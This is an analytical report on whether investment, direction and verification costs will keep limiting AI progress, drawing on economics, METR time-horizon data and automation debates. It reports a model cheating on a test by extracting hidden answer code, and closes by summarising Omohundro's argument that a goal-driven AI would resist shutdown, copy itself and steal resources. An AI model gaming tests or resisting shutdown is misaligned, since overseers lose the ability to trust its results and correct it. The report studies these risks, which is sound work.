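# Will Human Incentives Keep Constraining AI Progress?

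## What it means for incentives to constrain AI progress

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems with money from investors and from their other businesses. Their engineers work to give the systems new abilities. Customers then decide what to use the systems for, explain what they want and check the results. All of this takes money, time and effort, which people mostly put in because they expect to get more in return. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about whether those expectations will continue to determine how fast AI improves and which problems it solves.

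One view is that human incentives will keep constraining AI progress, because AI works only on what some person or organisation expects to be worth the cost. Human rewards and costs would then set the pace and direction of progress, a limit this report calls the incentive constraint. Opponents reply that AI could make the costs negligible, pay them itself or ignore them.

The constraint has three parts. Investment is the money for data centres, chips and salaries. Engineering effort is the skilled human work, such as designing algorithms and building tools, that makes AI systems able to do a task. Direction cost is the human time and money spent choosing a task for a system, specifying it and correcting the system as it works. Closely related to direction cost is verification cost, which is what people spend checking whether the output is right and safe to use.

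Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to draw up its surgeons' rota. Investors have already paid for the data centre, and engineers have made the system good at scheduling. A manager still has to write down that one surgeon never works Fridays and that two others share an anaesthetist, and then check the draft for double bookings. The developer can spread its costs over thousands of customers, but the manager's afternoon of work is useful only for this rota.

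### How people train a model and put it to work

Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. In the first, a network of billions of adjustable numbers predicts the next word across an enormous body of text, and a program adjusts the numbers to make each prediction slightly better. The second stage is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts simulated tasks with automatic graders, called training environments, and the program strengthens whatever tendencies led to high scores.

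Automatic grading requires answers that a program can check, which is easy to arrange in mathematics and coding but hard almost everywhere else. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress clearly sped up on several measures from about 2024, but cautioned that it may not have sped up on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. So the difficulty of checking answers already shapes AI before any customer pays for it.

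A trained model only takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools such as a code editor, returns the results to it, and repeats this loop until the task ends. The user describes the task in ordinary language. Each pass through the loop uses inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model.

That bill can be large. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a series about work inside the company, values the median researcher's use of coding agents in October at $2,400 a day. For the researcher at the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000, more than double September's. These figures are based on the list prices outside customers would pay, and OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower. The estimate in the title of Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every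 month* also values use at list prices.

### The payer's rule

The payer is the person, firm or government that bears the cost of having an AI system built or put to a task. A sensible payer attempts a task when its value, times the chance of success, exceeds the cost of compute plus direction plus verification plus a share of the engineering. In symbols:

p × V > C + D + K + E/n

Here V is what success is worth to the payer, and p is the chance of success. C, D and K are the costs of compute, direction and checking. E is the engineering cost of making the system able to do this kind of task, and n is the number of tasks that share that cost.

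In a hypothetical example, a task is worth $2,000 to a firm and an agent has a 50% chance of getting it right, so the expected value is $1,000. Compute costs $300. An employee whose time costs $150 an hour needs four hours to direct the agent and six to check its work, which adds $1,500. Ignoring engineering for now, the total cost is $1,800, so the firm doesn't try. Even if compute were free, the cost would be $1,500, still more than the expected value. But if compute stays at $300 and human time falls from ten hours to one, the cost drops to $450 and the firm goes ahead.

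With compute at $300, the firm breaks even at four hours and forty minutes of human time. A more reliable agent could also make the task worth automating, even if the employee spent just as long on it, but the agent would have to succeed more than 90% of the time. The firm may also have to recover engineering costs. The one-hour version leaves a surplus of $550, so if engineers spent $1.1 million giving the agent this skill, it would take more than 2,000 such tasks to earn the money back. A common office chore would easily reach that number, but a problem that only a few dozen people in the world have may not.

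The rule is a simplification, partly because it counts a failed attempt as worth zero, which is right only if somebody catches the failure. A rota with an unnoticed double booking is worse than no rota. OpenAI faces this risk in practice. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work there that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. A payer who skips the checking saves K but risks a loss that the inequality leaves out.

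Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theoretical model around this trade-off in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time and experience. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. They think having AI check AI breeds false confidence, because one system may miss the same errors as another. Much of their argument depends on the premise that verification stays tied to human time, which is disputed.

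Researchers were leaving human effort out of their measures of AI progress before today's agents existed. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) criticized the field for judging progress by performance alone, such as game scores or error rates. It argued that researchers should also count the resources needed to achieve that performance, including expert knowledge, human oversight, data, software, computing and calendar time. In the simplest version of its formula, a system's usefulness to a given user is the benefit of its performance minus the sum of those costs. The payer's rule adds a chance of success to that formula.

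A review of the publications behind twenty systems that play Atari video games found that nearly all reported performance, but nearly all left out the human intervention involved, even though it was relevant.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also explained the reasoning behind E/n. A developer incurs a system cost once and an application cost for each use, so with enough uses the average approaches the application cost alone. That makes it worth investing more at the start in a system that adapts easily. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which they called a breakthrough because the same method mastered Go, chess and shogi, even though it was not the best available combination of playing strength, computing and human input at Go. Developers of today's general-purpose models have taken this approach much further.

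The company that pays for automation doesn't always bear the whole burden. They observe that companies that replaced call-centre staff with phone menus and voice recognition cut their own wage bills but left customers to spend time and patience instead. The benefits to these companies exceeded their costs partly because customers took on some of the burden.

### What a time horizon measures

The chance of success is the most measured term in the rule. The best-known attempt to measure it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people take. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human task duration at which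 that curve predicts success half the time. The horizon is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 the test tasks were too short for the leading models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November 2026 it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Relaying a report by the news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person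 about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in AI time horizons looks more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily with length after that. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

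The larger problem for the payer's rule is the kind of task METR could use. Most of its tasks have been self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can apply. METR has already borne most of the direction cost by writing the instructions and most of the verification cost by building the grader, so the horizon measures p with much of D and K already paid.

The results look worse where nobody has done that preparation. The November update included some open-ended work, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one such test, in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. On real research tasks inside OpenAI in October, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time when the task would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of the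 time when it would take four to eight. On METR's tasks, the success rate doesn't fall to 50% until the work would take a person a working week.

Naam found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for vague requests and broken tools. For someone paying for an ordinary messy task, these in-house figures are probably a better guide than the headline horizon, though they have also been rising. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March.

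### Pace, direction and whose incentives

The incentive constraint combines three claims that people often conflate, though each can be false while the others are true. The pace claim is that incentives limit how fast AI progresses. The direction claim is that incentives determine what AI gets better at. The human claim is that the incentives that matter are human ones.

Anthropic's experience suggests that AI progress can speed up while people still direct it. METR's researchers reviewed the company's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they found its models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, yet staff told them that the models worked mainly as assistants.

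The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly describes agents speeding up the company's work while people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

The Anthropic estimate deserves some caution because the company removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the pace of progress still depended largely on spending.

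A doubling of speed, even if AI caused all of it, only loosens the constraint. Self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute, would be much stronger evidence against the pace claim. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated in September that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for that, though they seemed to be getting stronger. They presented the estimate as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

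Even then, the direction claim could still be true. If compute, direction and checking were all free, every task with any value to anybody would pass the payer's rule. Costs would no longer slow anything down, but work that no payer valued would still go undone. Directed technical change, the economic theory that research goes where people expect the most profit, could therefore hold whether progress is very fast or slow.

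People can also lose control of the direction of AI progress while their spending still limits its pace. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. People had chosen the task and could have stopped paying for the compute at any moment, but they still didn't get the work they wanted.

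The claim that these incentives are human is harder to test, because so far people or their organisations pay nearly every bill. But the inequality holds for any payer, and V could also be the value of an outcome to a software agent with its own account. Such an agent would also have limited compute, and it would choose the tasks with the highest return by its own values. Non-human incentives would then set both the pace and the direction of its work. A company whose AI managers choose every project on behalf of human shareholders is a less clear case. The shareholders' interest in profit still determines which projects survive, even if no shareholder could say what the projects are.

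## The case that human incentives will keep shaping what AI does

The economists and technologists who expect human incentives to go on shaping AI rarely argue for the whole of that position. Most defend one part and take the rest for granted. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. AI has no demand of its own. A system pursues only what people have trained it or told it to pursue.
2. Before a system works on a problem, somebody must want the result and pay for it.
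3. Human time stays scarce, so people cannot specify, check and put to use everything that AI could produce.
4. Money and attention therefore select the problems AI works on, and limit how fast it gets through them.

The claim that human incentives will keep shaping the direction of AI progress depends only on the premises about demand and payment. The claim about its pace also depends on human time staying scarce, and some of the people who put the most weight on incentives expect that scarcity to end.

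Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, defends the premise that AI has no demand of its own. He argues in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026) that a human always chooses the objective in machine learning. Training reduces a loss function, a formula that scores a model's mistakes, and somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. The people who rate a model's answers during reinforcement learning also pass on their preferences. Economists of AI call this contribution "judgment", which means knowing how much each possible outcome is worth to the person deciding.

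Gans explains where an AI system's aims come from, but people may still not get what they meant to ask for. The model that METR caught extracting a hidden answer was presumably pursuing a score that people had set. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, calls this kind of failure "distorted intelligence".

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) rely mainly on the premise that somebody has to pay. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the practice's managers could use it to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The technology is the same in both cases, so they expect market incentives to determine which happens. They think incentives also influence which flaws developers fix. The big developers have worked on models that mix up facts or fall for simple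 tricks, but seem to have put less effort into reducing flattery and overconfidence, which please users. This evidence is suggestive at best, since flattery may just be harder to remove.

Catalini and colleagues argue that human time will stay scarce because of the need for checking, while others attribute the scarcity to the slow work of changing how organisations run.

### How profit directs invention

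*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) sets out the standard model of a mechanism behind the payment premise. Suppose an inventor can build a machine for one of two groups of workers, A or B, and wants to know which machine would earn more.

The price effect favours machines that help to make expensive products, because the extra output sells for more and the buyer will pay more for the machine. The market-size effect favours machines that many workers can use, because the inventor can sell more of them. In the model, the profit from a machine for group A, divided by the profit from a machine for group B, is

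R = (P_A / P_B)^k × (L_A / L_B)

Here P_A and P_B are the prices of what the two groups produce, and L_A and L_B are the numbers of workers. The exponent k is greater than one and is larger where machines do more of the production.

The two effects pull against each other. If group A grows, more people can use its machine, but they also produce more, which lowers the price of their output. The result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers swap one group for the other when relative wages change. If existing technology stays the same, working the price change through the model gives

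R ∝ (L_A / L_B)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose group A doubles in size. If σ is 2, the price term falls by about 29% while the market doubles, so the machine for A becomes about 41% more profitable relative to the one for B. If σ is 0.5, the price term falls by three quarters and the relative profit halves. Inventors therefore favor the larger group when employers can easily substitute one group for the other, and the scarcer group when they can't.

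AI developers have an incentive to build skills that millions of office workers would use (the market-size effect) and skills that help scarce, expensive workers get more done (the price effect).

Researchers usually test the theory on drug development. They can't simply compare large markets with small ones, because a good new drug enlarges its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the American population. Older people take different medicines from younger people, so as the baby boomers aged, the potential market grew for some kinds of drug and shrank for others, for reasons unrelated to drug science. Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% larger potential market led to about 5% more new non-generic drugs. Their working paper, which also counted generics, gave a range of 4% to 6%. The effect generally held up after they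 controlled for earlier trends and changes in research technology.

Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues found a much weaker response in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*. They measured the market for a class of diseases by what patients, insurers and governments would spend on treatment during the life of a patent, and counted only drugs with a new active ingredient (new chemical entities). In their preferred estimate, a 1% larger market leads to about 0.25% more of these drugs.

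Both results support the claim that money influences the direction of research, but the estimates differ by a factor of twenty, so the drug evidence doesn't settle whether that influence is strong or weak. The estimates presumably differ partly because the teams counted different things, since a variant of an existing drug is easier to produce than a new ingredient.

A large market also isn't enough if the inventor can't collect the reward. Budish, Roin and Williams studied this problem in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), using data on cancer trials. Patents normally last 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before trials begin, so each year of testing leaves one less year of protected sales. Trials in advanced cancer finish sooner because patients survive for less time, while trials of prevention or early treatment can take many years.

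They found that companies underinvested in the long trials, and that the bias was stronger in private research than in publicly funded research. They checked this against blood cancers, where regulators often accept earlier signs of success, such as blood counts, in place of survival. Companies did more research on patients with long life expectancy where this shortcut existed. They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

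In the payer's rule, V must therefore mean the value that the payer can capture, which may be far less than the value to everyone. An AI developer could pass over an important problem because proving success would take ten years.

The comparison with drugs is limited because a heart drug does nothing for asthma, while the same language model can write code and summarise a contract. Training it on one skill may also improve another that nobody paid for. Money may therefore direct AI progress less closely than it directs medicine.

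### Incentives that favour automation

If profit directs research, governments could redirect research by changing what is profitable. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* that AI research needs this redirection because current rewards favour automation too much. They distinguish technologies that take over people's tasks from technologies that create new tasks for people. From the late 19th century, machines displaced farm workers, but new clerical and factory work more than made up for the loss. In their view, new tasks have not kept pace with automation over the past few decades.

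They worry most about "so-so" technologies, which are good enough for a firm to adopt but barely more productive than the workers they replace. People lose jobs, and the productivity gains are too small to create others.

Taxes alone can make a so-so technology profitable. Suppose a clerk earns $40,000 a year and a machine that does the same work costs $42,000. A firm would keep the clerk. But if the government charges a 10% payroll tax and leaves the machine untaxed, the clerk costs $44,000. The firm saves $2,000 by automating, even though the machine uses more resources than it frees.

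Acemoglu and Restrepo give other reasons to distrust the market here. Researchers and companies crowd into whichever approach is ahead, even if a neglected one could be more productive. Employers have no reason to count the social benefits of a job. Some useful applications also depend on people or institutions that may be unable or unwilling to adopt them. AI that tracked what each pupil found difficult would require more teachers with broader skills, and schools may lack the money to hire them. Hospitals and doctors might resist AI that lets nurses do more.

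Prestige matters as well as profit. Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that Silicon Valley over-rewards automation partly because leading researchers find it exciting. This is still a human incentive, but a tax wouldn't necessarily change it.

They conceded that nobody had definitive evidence of a wrong balance in AI. Their best evidence was that the American local labour markets most exposed to industrial robots had lower growth in jobs and wages. They were also writing when almost every commercial AI system did only one narrow task.

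Acemoglu returned to the subject in July 2026 in an essay called *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*. According to IANS's *AI discussion should focus on ‘pro-worker’ systems to avoid widening inequality*, he describes a trap of expectations. Businesses plan around automation tools because they assume technology companies will offer nothing else, and technology companies invest in those tools because they assume businesses want little else. Both could be acting sensibly, yet a market for tools that help workers would never start. The Chinese version of the essay on Huxiu (2026) lists his remedies: equal tax rates on labour and capital, public money for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and a market in which experts can sell high-quality data.

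The economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also want AI to do more for workers, but they partly blame computer science for the problem. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), they object to a design in which the user delegates a task, walks away and comes back to verify the result. They want agents to show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, so that a person can intervene halfway through. They also want careful agents to become fast enough for real conversation, because an agent that takes 20 minutes to answer each question is hard to collaborate with.

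Unger and Narayanan's best example is programming. Public code repositories record how people built software step by step, and coding agents that learned from them produce source code that a programmer can read and change. If open-source software had never existed, developers might have trained agents to output finished programs in a form that only machines can use. Unger and Narayanan think engineers would then have felt replaced. Law and medicine have no comparable public record of how professionals work. Companies are racing to collect one, mostly to automate those jobs, though they could use the same data to build tools for collaboration.

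### Whether choice can change the direction

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, think steering AI development would only delay it. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed which technologies people will develop, and in roughly what order. Their main evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and his coauthors also estimate that the computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

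These cases are weaker evidence than claimed. Hall and Héroult shared much of the same science, but they also faced the same demand for cheap aluminium. The theory of directed technical change would predict their coincidence, which doesn't show what they would have invented under different prices or taxes. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out whatever could have been invented but wasn't.

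Barnett and colleagues accept that a society can restrain a technology when good substitutes exist, as the United States did with nuclear power. They expect restraint to fail when a technology offers a large, quick advantage that nothing else can match, as nuclear weapons did, and they put full automation in this category. A cleaner with a vacuum still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. In their view, robots would still clean rooms because people want clean rooms and pay for them, but human time would no longer limit how many rooms get cleaned.

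Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that societies have changed the course of technology before. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, so people don't always adopt a good idea they already have. Governments and investors supported renewable energy through years when it couldn't compete with fossil fuels. AI itself owes a lot to choices that didn't maximise profit, including Google's publication of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and the donations that launched OpenAI.

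Drago also expects workers to pay for tools that help them compete with automation. They can do this only while they still have wages, so he wants engineers to start building the tools now. Both sides have a stake in the debate, since Drago co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs and the Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement.

Renewable energy is an imperfect precedent, because solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity. The dispute depends on whether a person with an AI tool can substitute for AI working alone as well as solar substitutes for coal. Suppose a correct contract is worth $10,000 to a firm. AI alone gets it right 90% of the time, and a lawyer using AI gets it right 95% of the time. The lawyer adds $500 of expected value, so the firm keeps her on the job if her time costs less than that. If AI alone reaches 94%, her time has to cost less than $100.

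Barnett and colleagues expect AI to eventually do virtually every job without human help. Wherever people still add enough value, employers have their own reasons to buy tools that help workers, and a modest subsidy could make a real difference.

Sanders and Schneier point to existing differences between countries. Chinese developers give away smaller, cheaper models that run on ordinary hardware. Swiss public institutions built the model Apertus with licensed data, public computers and hydropower. These cases show that different incentives can produce different versions of AI, with different costs and owners. They don't show a country turning away from automation, which would be a harder test of the Mechanize view.

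### Who would do the steering

Even if policymakers could change AI's direction, they might not know which direction is better. The Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, makes this objection in *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*. The inventor of the laser was still looking for uses for it years later. To identify a so-so technology in advance, an official would have to predict whether it will help workers or replace them, how much firms will gain, how it will affect jobs at their suppliers and customers, and which later inventions will build on it.

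EIG's main example is the mechanical telephone switch, which replaced many of the women who connected calls by hand. Women who lost their jobs were less likely to be working years later, and those who found new work often earned less. But later generations of young women found jobs elsewhere, and mechanical switches led to the digital ones that modern telecommunications depend on. A government that blocked the switch to protect operators might have delayed all of that. EIG also fears that the largest AI companies, which know far more than their regulators, would shape the rules to keep out competitors.

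This is a good argument against officials approving or rejecting particular AI products. It is much weaker against equal taxes on labour and machines, because those require no forecast about any technology. Demonstration projects fall in between. Officials have to choose what to demonstrate, but a bad choice wastes only one project's budget and leaves everyone else free to try something different.

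Steering may also become less useful as AI improves. *Steering Technological Progress*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, presents a model in which steering does more good where social safety nets work badly. In the model, the benefits of steering at first increase as technology makes labour less valuable. Past a critical point they decline, and governments do better to focus on redistributing income.

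Gans and Acemoglu argued about steering AI in early October 2026, when Gans answered the daily questions about AI that Acemoglu had begun posting on Twitter. Gans reads Acemoglu as wanting to confine AI to safe domains instead of relying on its training to prevent harm. He objects that this would discourage experiments and leave the remaining ones to a few organisations. He thinks most people might not know about AI at all if governments had taken this approach from the start. He would rather deal with harms as they appear, much as societies manage people with all their faults. He admits to a bias, since strict rules would probably have stopped his own AI start-up.

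His comparison with people is limited because a flaw in a popular model turns up everywhere people use it, not just in one workplace, as an employee's flaw would. Correcting harms afterwards also requires someone to notice them while they are still reversible.

Acemoglu also argues that if AI will transform jobs, science and politics as its developers promise, democratic institutions should choose its direction, with experts in a smaller role. He anticipates the objections that politics is too polarised, that most citizens don't understand AI well enough, that competition between companies and countries provides enough discipline, and that the industry's leaders are ethical enough to trust. He finds much of this unconvincing. On polarisation, he replies that big decisions sometimes bring societies together.

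Gans agrees that staff at AI labs impose their own choices on everyone else, sometimes without anyone noticing. So both economists accept that people direct AI, but they disagree about how a society should find out what it wants from AI. Gans's preference for experiment has its own drawback, because only the uses that somebody can afford to try get tested.

### Adoption at the speed of people and institutions

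In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that human time will stay scarce. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption by individuals and organisations. A company can get a better model overnight, but it still has to find out where the model is reliable, retrain staff and reorganise work.

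Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned factories around small motors on individual machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

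Acemoglu's July essay gives a more recent example. According to Huxiu, the program Dragon NaturallySpeaking transcribed speech with 95% accuracy in 1997, but consumers got almost no benefit for the next two decades because of company takeovers, poor choices of market and incompatible software. Acemoglu expects that AI could replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years and will add about 1.5% to GDP, though he calls the 5% figure "no more than a guesstimate" in Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*.

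Some problems persist even when people know how to solve them. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, writing in Persuasion in 2026, describes South Asian cities such as Hyderabad and Dhaka that struggle to supply clean water. Engineers know how to build a good system, and development banks have been willing to fund one. But residents don't trust the government with their money, businesses don't want the disruption of construction, and armed gangs profit from reselling water to the poor.

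Fukuyama thinks AI will help analyse such problems but do little to carry out the solutions. Part of his argument is already weak. For instance, he says a language model can't message the people involved, but an agent with an email account can, although the residents would still have to believe what it wrote.

The most serious reply to the normal-technology view is that AI companies don't have to wait for other organisations to adopt AI. A hospital may take ten years to adopt a new tool, but an AI lab can use a new model on its own code the same day. Its staff already understand the technology, and a failed experiment on a computer harms no patients. The rapid growth of coding-agent use inside OpenAI is consistent with this argument. AI could therefore improve quickly inside the labs while most organisations were still working out how to use earlier models. More capable agents might then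 take over much of the work of adoption, such as connecting old databases, or help to run new companies that have no old habits to change.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for hospitals and water systems than for the labs. Faster progress at the labs can't make patients in a long trial age more quickly, or make a city's residents trust their government. But the labs depend on outside money, so slow adoption could eventually slow them too, because customers who get little from the current models have less reason to pay for the next ones.

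## The case that AI could escape human incentives

Slow adoption can hold the labs back only while AI depends on people's money and time. That dependence could end, or stop mattering, in at least five ways. AI systems could work out what people want from very little instruction, improve themselves without human researchers, or earn the money to fund their own expansion. They could also pursue goals that nobody paid for, or operate in an economy that no longer needs people.

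These arguments have different consequences. Easier instruction, automated research and self-financing could speed up AI progress while people still choose what AI does. A system with its own aims, or an economy that doesn't need human labour, could take that choice away.

### When systems work out what people want

Much of what people explain to an AI system is already on record. For example, if a hospital's old rotas show that one surgeon never works Fridays, a system that can read them doesn't need the manager to explain this. A system that knew the hospital well could also propose tasks nobody had thought of, such as moving a clinic to shorten a waiting list, for the manager to approve or reject. People who expect this to become normal don't expect human time to stay scarce.

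The idea that AI could escape human incentives is old but has no standard defence. The statistician I. J. Good (1962) expected intelligent machines to make useful political and economic suggestions, partly to deal with unemployment and other problems they had caused. He assumed that people would have given the machines suitable motives. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a similar possibility for AI research, in which AI systems would handle the whole process, from formulating research questions to testing the finished product.

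Old rotas record what happened, which isn't always what anyone wanted. A surgeon may have avoided Fridays because of a weekly clinic that has since closed. An AI system could ask her in a few seconds, but reducing the demand on people's attention is harder. If agents propose 200 sensible tasks a day and a manager spends five minutes on each, reviewing them all would take her 16 hours and 40 minutes.

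She could let the system choose tasks for her, using its own estimate of what each is worth to her. Directing it would then take her almost no effort, but the value in the payer's rule would still be hers. If the estimates were good, human wants would shape AI's work more fully than they do now, because wants too small to be worth explaining would also count. If the estimates were bad, someone would have to find that out, so verification would still take effort. Easier direction therefore weakens the constraint but doesn't remove it.

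### Research without added human effort

The second argument is that progress can speed up without more human work. Good (1966) gave the classic version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He considered a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. The better one could presumably do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

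Good thought this would more likely than not happen within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). The date was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The bigger gap in the reasoning is that each improvement may still be harder than the last, even for a machine that can design a better machine. If the difficulty grows faster than the machine's ability, progress slows down.

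Forethought tries to fill this gap for software alone, assuming the amount of hardware stays fixed. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the computers used for training can afterwards run many copies. In 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that they could run hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second, and expected the number to reach millions within a few years. If each copy could do the work of a top researcher, an AI developer could expand its research workforce enormously without hiring anyone.

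The early copies might be much less useful than that. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a system could need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. More efficient software would then raise the number of people the copies could match. The loop speeds up by itself if each doubling of software capacity takes less than twice the research effort of the one before.

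Nothing in this loop gives AI a purpose of its own. The report assumes that AI companies keep pursuing what they see as their short-term interests, so people still supply the computers and decide what the copies work on. Good likewise expected the first machine to cost so much that people would need to weigh its value before building it. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress at a steady rate by adding barriers when it felt too fast and removing them when it felt too slow, much as governments did with COVID restrictions.

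Each choice could cover a very large amount of progress, though. Their rough guess is that full automation might shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months. If it doubled every month, a board that set the research budget once a year would approve twelve doublings at a time, or roughly a 4,000-fold improvement. The board would still choose the direction, but it would have few chances to change its decision.

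### AI that pays for its own growth

Even automated researchers need chips and electricity, but the third argument is that people need not keep paying for them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) formalises this argument in a model with three inputs to production: physical capital, human labour, and "artificial labour", which does work like a person but which a company can own and multiply like a machine.

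Workers matter twice in this model, because they produce things and because their savings help to pay for investment. Automation could therefore undermine itself by cutting the wages that finance it. Edhan and Hellman define "automation breakaway" as the point at which it no longer needs workers' savings. In symbols, breakaway requires

s_K × Y_K + s_A × Y_A ≥ I

Here Y_K is income from physical capital and Y_A is income from artificial labour. The owners save shares s_K and s_A of those incomes, and I is the investment needed to maintain and extend the automated system.

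Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. Owners of machines and AI earn 40 and save 40% of it, while workers earn 60 and save 10%. If automation needs 20 units of investment, the owners save only 16, so the other 4 must come from workers. Now suppose automation goes further, so that owners earn 58 and the investment needed rises to 22. The owners now save 23.2 and can fund all of it themselves.

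Total output in this example fell from 100 to 98. This matches one of the model's odder results, that automation can become better able to finance itself while making the economy slightly less productive. This happens if enough income shifts to the people whose saving pays for automation. In the model, adding artificial labour always increases savings outside the workforce, but it lowers wages only where AI substitutes closely for people.

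The money would still have owners, and although the model holds their saving rates fixed, real owners could decide to take the cash instead of reinvesting it. After breakaway, the pace of automation would no longer depend on workers' savings, but the choice of its direction would be concentrated among owners, who also have human incentives.

A change in the law could alter this. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity for AI agents called the A-corp, and accepts that successful A-corps would accumulate resources. An agent with its own account could then pay for things itself. But it would have no reason to buy anything in particular unless it also had aims that differ from those of the people who built it.

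### Aims that nobody paid for

One argument is that AI could develop its own aims, and with them its own demand. In a 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro illustrated this with a chess-playing robot (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). He argued that a powerful enough robot would try to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it could not play chess while unplugged. He said it would also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. The talk condensed Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argues that a system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully.

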